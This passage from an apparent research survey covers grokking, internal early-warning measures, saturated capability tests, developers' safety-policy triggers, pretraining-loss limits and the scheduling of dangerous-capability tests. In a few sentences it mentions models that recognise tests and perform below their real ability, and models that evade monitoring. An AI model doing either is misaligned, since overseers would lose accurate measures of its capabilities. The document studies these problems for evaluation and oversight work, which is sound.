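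Weight size can't be the whole explanation, though. The best-known run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, although Nanda and colleagues found that their own network never grokked without some form of regularisation, such as weight decay. On one task in Lin and Wang's *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the total size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the plateau. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that weight decay isn't sufficient, because the choice of training examples also limits how far a network can generalise. If no training example lies close enough to part of the table, the network won't learn that part.

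The slow-features explanation has two versions. In the "lazy-to-rich" version, the features hardly change until a transition, when they start to reorganise. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues tested this in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) by measuring how well a network's internal representations separate the possible answers. They randomly projected the representations into fewer and fewer dimensions and recorded the smallest number of dimensions at which straight boundaries could still separate the answers at least half the time. A lower number means better separation.

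This number fell gradually from early in training. If the features had not been improving, it would have stayed level until accuracy on unseen examples began to rise. Across three tasks and two types of network, about 20% to 80% of the total improvement on training examples came before that rise. On unseen examples, the figure was 5% to 50%. Chou and colleagues conclude that the features improve slowly throughout training, while the output layer fits the training set more quickly.

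None of the three explanations covers every case. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression, which has fixed features and nothing resembling a circuit. They could also cause the delay by adding irrelevant inputs to the data. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that can grok without weight decay. Noise left over from fitting irrelevant inputs can keep that model's accuracy down even after it has nearly learned the useful pattern. Late generalisation probably has several causes, so a measure designed around one of them may not detect the others.

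### Twenty runs at a nearly flat loss

In many grokking experiments, the training loss keeps falling slowly during the plateau, so a close observer could still see that something was changing. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan asked whether a network could also generalise while its training loss stayed nearly flat and well above zero.

They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units to do addition modulo 31, using 768 of the 961 possible pairs for training and holding out the other 193. After development runs, they fixed the settings and chose the window from update 4,500 to update 12,000 before starting 20 new runs. Each new run had its own starting weights and its own split of the pairs.

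| Measurement within the window | Result across the 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% at every update |
| Variation in training loss | 6.3% to 7.8% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4% |
| Update at which a refitted output layer reached 90% on held-out pairs | 6,500 in every run |
| Update at which the network itself reached 90% | 9,631 to 11,665 |

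To test what the hidden layer had learned, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan froze it at intervals and fitted a new output layer to it, using only the training pairs. They never put this new layer into the network. The refitted layer reached 90% accuracy at least 3,100 updates before the network did, so the hidden layer already contained what was needed to add unseen pairs while the network's own output layer was still getting many of them wrong.

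This can happen while the loss is flat because the loss measures only the average confidence in the right answer on the training pairs. The loss in the window was about 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.5), or 22%, for the correct sum. With 31 possible answers, a network that gives the correct sum 22% is right as long as no other answer gets more. A network that has memorised the training pairs and one that has learned to add can both assign 22% to each correct sum in training, so they would have the same training loss but very different results on unseen pairs.

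The weights also have to keep moving while the loss is flat. In this experiment, the update rule took fixed-length steps however small the gradient was. Weight decay kept shrinking the weights, which helped stop the network from simply growing more confident in its predictions. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that a flat loss and late generalisation can occur together. In one theorem, the loss varies by less than half a percent while held-out accuracy goes from zero to 100%. But the proofs start from specially constructed weights and don't show that ordinary training would reach them.

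The effect depends on the settings. On a stricter test, one-layer networks passed in 9 of 10 runs with modulus 23, 4 of 10 with modulus 31, and none with modulus 47, 61 or 101. Networks with three, four and five hidden layers passed in 40, 39 and 38 of 40 runs with modulus 31, but no runs passed when the modulus or the width changed without retuning. With a simpler update rule, the networks still generalised, but their training loss kept falling meanwhile.

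### Can internal measures give a warning?

To be useful as a warning, an internal measure has to change well before the ability appears, stay unchanged when the ability isn't coming, and be computable before researchers have seen the finished ability. Restricted loss fails the last requirement, since Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five frequencies. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to saved checkpoints, so nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective.

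For a dangerous capability, that would mean identifying the warning sign by studying a model that already has the capability. The sign could still help with the next model if that model acquires the capability in the same way.

Lin and Wang tested two classes of measure on a different task, deciding whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both odd or both even). Because the rule is simple and known, they could build a version of restricted loss for it directly. They looked at four runs in which the network fitted its training examples and then stayed near chance on unseen ones for at least 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did.

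The other measures track how far the weights have moved from their starting values and how strongly the hidden layers represent the rule. That distance levelled off early in training, and the representation of the rule stayed near zero until around the time the network generalised. Even an observer who knew the rule completely would have had very little warning that the network was about to generalise. Nanda and colleagues found steady hidden progress in modular addition, but this doesn't seem to be a general feature of grokking.

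Lin and Wang did find an earlier sign of generalisation by changing the weight decay for 500 epochs and then restoring it. Early in the plateau, these temporary changes shifted the time of generalisation in no consistent way. Later, stronger weight decay reliably brought it forward and weaker weight decay reliably delayed it. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% accuracy. But seeing the pattern requires training each altered copy until it generalises, and one example run needed 3,310 copies. The method is useful for studying how grokking works, but it can't be used as an early warning.

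Other measures have similar problems. *ILDR* (2026) reports that the total size of the weights usually changes at or after the jump, and proposes instead tracking how cleanly the internal representations separate the classes. Gu and colleagues designed a simple measure that follows the test loss almost exactly, so it is a good substitute for the test loss but doesn't change any earlier.

Some methods need only labelled examples, not knowledge of the algorithm that a network will learn. One is the separation measure of Chou and colleagues, which improved before accuracy did. But they present it as a way to diagnose training and don't report how often it would give false alarms. Another method is to refit the output layer. In one-layer networks, the refitted layer became accurate long before the network itself did. But when Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tried this on small transformers, the refitted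 layer reached 50% accuracy after the network in all 30 runs, typically 500 to 1,200 updates later.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows that promising measures can fail. One group of measures that needed no labels seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before grokking. In a confirmation test specified in advance, they raised alarms on new runs that never generalised. They had largely been detecting which networks Howe had intervened on. Another forecaster, which combined several internal signals, gave 10,400 steps of warning under ordinary training but stopped working when the training method changed.

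Howe had more success with a different skill, continuing a repeated sequence. This skill depends on an attention pattern, identified in earlier research, in which the model looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers that could learn the skill and 15 that could not, because they had only one layer or their training text contained no repetition. The attention pattern appeared a median of 975 steps before the skill, a lead of about 15% of the training run, and it never appeared in the 15 networks that could not learn the skill. An alarm based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, gave 50 steps of warning.

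Howe then tried to break this rule by designing an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn the skill. Requiring an early behavioural sign at the same time as the attention pattern removed all ten false alarms. Howe also found that the skill arrived at a fairly constant multiple of the alarm step, about 1.19. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict the skill at around step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. With the range fixed in advance, the prediction held in all five new runs.

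This is the best evidence so far that anyone can forecast when a skill will arrive, but it covers only one skill in very small models. Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. A leading developer also has only one full-scale training run and no blocked versions for measuring false alarms.

### Does grokking happen in large language models?

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that grokking matters in practice (*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, 2025). They argue that it occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. On other data, researchers have typically had to induce it by starting with greatly inflated weights, and attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. They also note that the choice of metric can exaggerate the jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued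 about emergent abilities.

Several of the experiments support them. Chou and colleagues re-examined a case from Liu and colleagues in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits. The recipe multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The network's final accuracy was about 80%, while a much older method reaches nearly 98% on the same task. Its internal representations got worse during the plateau, so it was not making hidden progress. When Chou and colleagues used standard settings, the delay disappeared. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also started with a greatly enlarged first layer. On Lin and Wang's task, only 105 of 1,000 networks showed a long plateau followed by a sharp rise to high accuracy.

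Pretraining a language model is also very different from these experiments because the model typically sees each text about once, whereas Power and colleagues' network saw each equation about 110,000 times. The language model therefore has far less opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise later.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report a local form of grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They grouped samples of its training text by when the loss on them settled at a low level, then matched each group with similar test questions. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching text had flattened, and the delay was longer for harder material. They found no point at which the whole model generalised at once.

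OLMoE routes each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, and Li and colleagues measured these routes during training. After the loss on a text had settled, the routes for different texts became more alike, and this change correlated with the model's scores on standard tests. The measure uses only training text, so a developer could calculate it with little compute and without running a test. But a correlation across ten checkpoints of one model is not enough to forecast when a particular ability will appear.

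The evidence for the delay itself is also weak. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and this grouping partly produces the rise in each group's accuracy around that point. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the study gave each checkpoint extra training before testing it, so pretraining alone may not explain the results. They also criticise the study for defining grokking by training loss, without comparing seen and unseen examples.

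Muckatira and colleagues made such a comparison for grammar. They trained models with 35 million to 130 million weights and, every 100 training steps, checked which of two nearly identical sentences each model assigned the higher probability. The phrase that determines the right answer had appeared word for word in the training text for some pairs but not others. On five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on pairs with familiar phrases. For each pattern, in at least two of three runs of the 60-million-weight model, the lag on unfamiliar phrases was larger than random splits of the same pairs would produce.

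This is good evidence that seeing an exact phrase in training helps a model before it comes to rely on a general rule, although phrases in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier. It is not evidence of learning hidden by a flat curve, because the experiment covered only the first 2,000 training steps, when a language model's loss is normally still falling quickly.

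There is better evidence for a more ordinary kind of hidden progress, in which an internal mechanism forms before the ability that uses it, and the model need not have memorised its training data first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge, just before rapid improvement. Howe checked public checkpoints from three families of language models and found that the attention pattern used for copying came before the copying skill in all three. In OLMo 2, the pattern had already formed after 1 billion tokens, when the skill was still absent. Both were present at the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens.

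Jeffares and van der Schaar are probably right that dramatic grokking is rare in pretraining. No study has shown a large language model gaining a major new ability long after its overall loss had gone flat. According to the survey, nobody has shown that the delays measured in small networks carry over to large-scale pretraining either. A developer therefore has no good reason to expect a hidden jump behind every plateau. But the absence of a visible warning is weak reassurance, because most dangerous capabilities have no validated internal measure.

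The objection is also weaker for later stages of training. Developers often fine-tune models on small, specialised datasets and may go through them several times, which is closer to the conditions that produce grokking. Fine-tuning still involves far fewer passes than the original grokking experiments, and it starts from a model that already has many general features, so the long delays may not occur. If they do, a developer who stops monitoring the model once it fits the training examples would miss the learning that follows.

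## How safety policies respond to flat or saturated tests

Since few internal warning signs are reliable yet, developers judge dangerous capabilities mostly by testing finished models. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. To show that a model is below a threshold, developers usually choose a test that any model above it should pass, and report that the new model failed. This is called a rule-out argument. For example, a model that could replace an AI researcher should be able to speed up slow training code, so a model that fails to do this can't replace the researcher.

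The argument works only if the test is easier than the dangerous task and the developer has made a serious effort to bring out the model's ability. It applies only to the model that was tested. Within those limits it is a good argument, because nobody has to work out what a score means outside the test.

### What saturation does to the argument

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A model above the threshold would fail a test 5% of the time, and a model below it would fail 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the probability to (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.6%. A pass raises it to about 51%.

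Suppose that models below the threshold have improved so much that they pass 95% of the time too. A pass then leaves the probability unchanged at 10%. The developer has lost its evidence that the model was safe, although saturation isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. One possible response is to strengthen the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

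When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its safety policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold based partly on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said that Claude could not do the job.

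Such a survey has some value, because people who use a model every day see failures that a fixed test would miss. But even if all 16 researchers in a random sample say no, up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. The respondents also worked for the company whose model they were judging. And the question allows only two answers, so the result could stay at "no" while the share of the job that models can do rises from 30% to 90%, just as a score on a task with all-or-nothing marking can stay at zero while a model improves.

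### Are benchmarks ceasing to set upper bounds?

METR's time-horizon suite had too few hard tasks for the same model. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, argued that this would become normal. The researcher expected that, if progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

Cost is a large part of the argument. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, cost around $100,000, which seemed shockingly expensive to many academics in 2024. Adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's suite, with two people timed on each, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. The researcher estimates the cost at more than a million dollars. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, wages would total only $160,000, so the estimate assumes specialists who cost about six times as much. Either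 sum is small for a leading AI company. Time may be the harder constraint, since models could master a benchmark before it is finished.

The alternatives also have problems. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have an AI model with people who don't, which gets closer to the question of real harm. But a recent one on biology took months, and by the time such a study ends, the model it tested may no longer be the best available. Forecasters are quicker but may know little about the field, and outsiders have reason to distrust a company's survey of its own employees. Independent auditors with access to confidential information could avoid some of these problems, but the practice is very new and depends on public trust in the auditors. Another suggestion is to test models on unsolved problems. But once someone publishes a solution, later models may have seen it in training, so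 a fair comparison would have to test several models at the same time.

METR's November 2026 update shows that a well-funded team could still raise a test's ceiling somewhat by adding harder tasks. But models can already finish tasks about a working week long, and if that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will approach four working weeks by mid-2027. METR's newest tasks may then be too easy to measure the best models.

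The researcher also points out that people searching for better upper bounds are assuming that models' true capabilities are low enough to be reassuring. If models keep improving, even an accurate test will eventually show that they have crossed a threshold.

### What triggers a new assessment

Developers have meanwhile moved away from fixed tests. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how its own requirements changed:

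| Version | What sets the timing | What Anthropic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A three-month interval | Results on tests specified in advance, with a sixfold safety buffer |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements | A positive case that the model is far enough below each threshold |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, plus extra analyses for some models | Reasoning about capabilities, threats and safeguards together |

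A buffer protects against a model crossing a threshold between tests. Suppose a model would need at least six times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) to reach the threshold. If the developer tests again after a fourfold increase, the test will happen before the model gets there. This works only if ability grows smoothly with effective compute. Anthropic dropped the precise buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support one. It also lengthened the time between tests because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

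Under version 3.4, Anthropic no longer says in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is sensible if tests become obsolete within a year, but outsiders will find it harder to notice when the company has lowered its standard of evidence, because they have no earlier promise to compare with the result.

Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (behaviour that departs from what its developers intend) or from automated research. A release that is no more capable than an analysed model needs no new analysis. Anthropic can also assess similar models as a group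 if it justifies the grouping.

If the tests have saturated, a much better model may score only slightly higher, and its developer may conclude that the old analysis still applies. A series of small improvements can also avoid a new analysis. Suppose that a rise of five index points counts as significant, and that a developer releases five models in a row, each three points above the last, so that the fifth is 12 points above the first. If each model is compared with the first, the third model triggers a new analysis. But if a brief analysis of each model is enough to make it the new reference, no model triggers one. Anthropic's wording counts analyses in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, so the protection depends on how thorough those analyses are.

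The regular risk reports are a safeguard that does not depend on measured progress. Anthropic must publish one at least every six months, even if all its scores have been flat, and the reports must cover every publicly deployed model.

Other frameworks have used different triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, covered any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards did not address. This included every new frontier model, but minor updates only if they brought an unexpectedly large gain. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By February 2025, the company had replaced these numbers with regular testing, with the option of testing more often if rapid progress made its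 safety margin too thin.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does not require independent outside evaluators to test a model for a given risk if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full risk assessment. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the older one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and there must be no known difference between the two that would be likely to increase the risk. Two models at the ceiling of a saturated benchmark would meet the condition on scores however different they were, so the choice of benchmarks and the search for other differences matter a great deal.

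### A threshold based on the rate of progress

For one dangerous capability, the automation of AI research, Anthropic has tried to measure the consequences instead of the ability itself. Under version 3.4 of its safety policy, either of two conditions crosses the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that overall AI progress reaches at least double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. For this second condition, it must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase.

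"Double" here means two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so doubled progress would mean 81-fold growth. Growth of 18-fold, twice the normal multiple, would be only about 32% faster than normal on a logarithmic scale.

Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index from internal and public benchmarks to measure the rate of progress. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, traces the use of this version to the safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, an especially powerful model from spring 2026. The slope ratio is the recent rise in points per year divided by the earlier rise. A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 would meet the numerical part of the threshold if the earlier period is the right baseline.

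Mythos Preview produced a high ratio. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Anthropic's scores, interprets them as showing at least half a year's normal progress in two months, a ratio of 3 or more. However, the recent period in this comparison was very short. If normal progress is 15 points a year, two months should bring 2.5 points, so an error of 2.5 points in a single new score would change the ratio by 1. Epoch AI's own interval for Gemini 3 Pro spans 6.9 points, from 151.5 to 158.4.

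A slope ratio above 2 can easily appear, as it did with older models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three successive Sonnet models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic released them about four months apart, in June 2024, October 2024 and February 2025. The score rose by 3 points and then by 7, so the slope ratio was 2.3. The third model was Anthropic's first to offer extended reasoning, which is a more likely cause of the faster rise than AI systems taking over the company's research.

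New training methods can also raise the slope ratio for years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024, a ratio of 1.9, and METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. This is presumably why Anthropic compares new progress with the fastest earlier stretch. The choice of baseline matters a lot, since doubling the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models gives 12, while doubling the 14 points a year of reasoning models gives 28.

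Many people attributed the doubling of Anthropic's slope in late 2025 to AI agents helping to build AI. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was instead getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's increase, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist's explanation is plausible, but the index can't show which explanation is right. That would take other evidence, such as records of how much research work the agents did and how much longer it would have taken without them.

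The ratio can also stay at 1 while automation advances. For example, progress might hold steady at 14 points a year while AI tools come to account for 10 of those points because everything else has slowed. Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026 partly to make clear that this would not cross the threshold. It reasons that the trend could simply continue if the slowdown from other causes keeps cancelling out the help from AI. But the level curve does not show how long the two effects will stay in balance, and if the other causes stopped getting worse, progress could speed up quickly. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that it has been difficult to turn into a measurement.

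### METR's review of a rule-out argument

External review offers some protection when such judgements are hard to check. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to obtain an external review when a risk report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. Anthropic decides whether a model is above that threshold, so the requirement depends on one of the policy's hardest measurements. The company has said it will work towards regular external reviews even when they are not required.

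In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

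Relying on limited capabilities is consistent with Anthropic's policy. Under the policy, the case for safety may at first be simple and depend heavily on what models cannot do, but developers will need more evidence about monitoring and behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's findings suggest that this additional evidence is not yet strong enough to replace evidence of limited capabilities. Until it is, the verdict of low risk depends on measuring capabilities correctly, so a false plateau would do more damage than it would at a company with strong safeguards. Scores could also look flat because a model recognises a test and performs below its real ability.

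### Can a loss curve set the limit?

Pretraining loss avoids most of these problems. It needs no human baselines, and it has no fixed set of questions that a model could eventually answer in full. Lorica observes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Pachocki's proposal for common limits on loss would use it in safety policy.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where a model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about one half. He doesn't know what those abilities will be and concedes that current tests may not cover them. Going past a limit would require a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Altman and Brockman backed a similar plan later that month.

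The main advantage of a limit of this kind is that it would cover abilities for which nobody has written a test. But loss is only loosely linked to particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the race to build advanced AI, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The window is also narrow. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI's loss would cross it in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier pace.

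Loss per token is not directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 900 on a passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. The first model's loss per token is 0.90. The second's is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window, although it predicts the passage no better. Measuring loss per character would remove the discrepancy, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was not difficult. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for measuring every company's models.

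Kaplan uses OpenAI's own models to show how much a limit on loss would miss. Faisal reports the figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss usually gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, so a high loss is poor evidence that a model isn't capable. A rule-out argument works only if every dangerous model has a low loss, but reinforcement learning can make a model more dangerous without lowering its loss.

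Supporters of the proposal can accept this and still want a limit. Ivanov infers from the open-weight models that, if the result carries over to closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. He adds that this might even be the right amount of slowing. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal because a first shared standard could be extended to other stages of training.

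### Gaming the number and saving up progress

A company might also raise its loss on purpose. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A less obvious trick would be to multiply every probability by 0.9 and spread the remaining 10% over tokens that almost never occur. The model's first choice would stay the same, but its loss would rise by about 0.105, as much as OpenAI's loss falls in eight months at the recent pace.

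Larsen and colleagues expect auditors could catch crude attempts to game pretraining loss by reading the training code and giving the model a little extra training to recover hidden abilities. It's less clear what auditors should do if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once or changes its tokenizer, possibly for legitimate reasons. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, thinks it would be easy to game and prefers limits on the compute that companies use.

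Stein-Perlman's other objection would apply even if every company were honest. During a pause at a fixed loss, researchers would keep finding better algorithms without using them in a large pretraining run. If a company then broke the agreement, or a rival stole the algorithms, capability could rise quickly towards its earlier trend. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and want limits on algorithmic research as well. They don't think the overhang makes the proposal harmful, since the pause would provide more time and developers could lift the loss limit gradually. The loss curve would show a long plateau during such a pause, but the plateau's length would not indicate how much capability could increase with the next model.

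*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange by 凤凰网科技, describes Kaplan's worry that a limit on one part of training could lead companies to put more into reinforcement learning in the meantime, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

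Kaplan proposes tracking three measures instead of capping loss alone: a capability score for the fully trained model, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the numbers. These measures are closer to what people are worried about, but they have difficulties that loss does not. A capability score needs benchmarks hard enough to separate the best models, and Anthropic has struggled to define AI's effect on research in its own policy. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would weaken any test of whether they can evade a monitor.

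Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a rule that depends less on test scores. Companies would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing similar concerns about self-improvement. A fixed delay is easy to verify, but someone would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, and saturated tests could fail to distinguish them from other models.

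## When testing for dangerous capabilities can be reduced

Scores can fail to show which models have advanced, so a cautious developer might run every test on every model all the time. That would be expensive and would take up the time of experts who could be writing better tests. The developer has to decide how much testing is enough, and how much a record of flat scores should change that amount.

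Engineers have a similar problem with standby equipment, such as a backup generator or a stored missile, which can break without anyone noticing until somebody tests it or needs it. Kamins (1960), in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, worked out how often to check defence systems of this kind, weighing their readiness against the cost. A dangerous capability resembles a hidden fault because it can appear and start doing harm before the next test reveals it.

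### The best interval between tests

Suppose that each round of testing costs c, that dangerous jumps in ability happen at an average rate of r a year, and that a jump does harm worth k a year until a test reveals it. A developer who tests every T years pays for 1/T rounds a year, which costs c/T. A jump is equally likely at any moment between two rounds, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 and does harm worth kT/2. With r jumps a year, the total yearly cost is

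cost = c/T + rkT/2

Testing more often raises the cost of the tests and lowers the harm. The slope of the total with respect to T is −c/T² + rk/2, and the total is lowest where this slope is zero:

T = √(2c / (rk))

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the engineering textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the same formula for machinery and notes that it has the form of a classic rule for how often to reorder stock.

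Suppose a round of tests costs $0.5 million, r is 0.5 a year (one jump every two years), and k is $100 million a year. Then T = √(2 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 100)) = √0.02 = 0.141 years, or about 52 days. At that interval, testing costs $3.5 million a year and the expected harm is another $3.5 million. Testing once a year would cut the testing cost to $0.5 million but raise the expected harm to $25 million. Small errors in T matter little, because doubling or halving it raises the total by only 25%.

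The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- Jumps arrive at random at a steady rate, and testing does not change that rate.
- Each round takes no time and reveals any jump that has already happened.
- Harm builds up steadily until a test reveals the jump, and then stops.
- A second jump before the next round is unlikely.

The last one is harmless here. Exact formulas in *Inspection Policies* do without it and give 51 days if the developer minimises the cost up to the first jump, or 53 days if it minimises the cost per year.

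The rate need not stay steady either. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* lets the number of checks per year vary over time. In the textbook's version of this method, the developer puts the current value of r into the formula. If r rises fourfold during a large training push, the developer should test twice as often until the push is over.

Real tests also miss some jumps. If each round has an independent chance d of catching a jump, the average delay becomes T(1/d − 1/2), because every miss adds another full interval. The best interval is then √(c / (rk(1/d − 1/2))), which is about 30 days when d is 0.5. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for more general cases. But a test that misses a jump because its token limit is too low will probably miss it again next month, and testing more often would not fix that.

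### What a flat record is worth

Nobody knows r for dangerous capabilities, so a developer has to start from a guess and update it. A gamma distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. It has two settings, a shape and a rate, and its average is the first divided by the second. With a shape of 1 and a rate of 2 years, the average is 0.5 jumps a year. Each jump adds one to the shape and each year of testing adds one to the rate, so the updated estimate is

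r = (1 + jumps) / (2 + years)

| Flat record | Estimated r | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 52 days |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 73 days |
| 6 years | 0.125 | 103 days |
| 23 years | 0.04 | 6 months |
| 98 years | 0.01 | 1 year |

Six years without a jump cut the estimated rate r to a quarter but only double the best interval between tests, T, because T is inversely proportional to the square root of r. On these figures, a developer would need almost a century without a jump before yearly testing became the best choice. One jump at the end of the six years would bring the interval back to 73 days.

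These numbers are right only if the tests would have revealed every jump. If the tests would have revealed only half of all jumps, the six years count as three, and r is 0.2 instead of 0.125. Years when the test was saturated don't count at all.

The developer should also measure its record in effective compute rather than calendar years, because new abilities come from training. Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and the developer counts each ninefold increase as one year of record. If effective compute grew only 81-fold over six calendar years, the record counts as two years, and r is 0.25 per ninefold increase. If the developer now plans another 81-fold increase within one year, it should expect 0.5 jumps in that year. The best testing interval is then 52 days again, the same as with no flat record. OpenAI's pretraining may have followed this pattern, if gw is right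 about its two-year lull.

The record also needs to cover several training methods, because six flat years under one method are mostly evidence about that method. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much additional methods help. If every possible chance of a jump seemed equally plausible at the start, and m methods have produced no jump, the probability that the next method will produce one is 1/(m + 2), which is one in three after one method and one in eight after six.

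A new training method therefore makes part of the record less relevant. One way to allow for this is to count only a share of the flat years. Counting three of the six years gives an r of 0.2 and an interval of 82 days, while counting none gives 52 days. The share is a matter of judgement. Training for longer with the old method might justify counting nearly all the flat years, while a new kind of reward might justify counting very few, since a change of reward led to the late jump in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

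### Cheap tests between expensive ones

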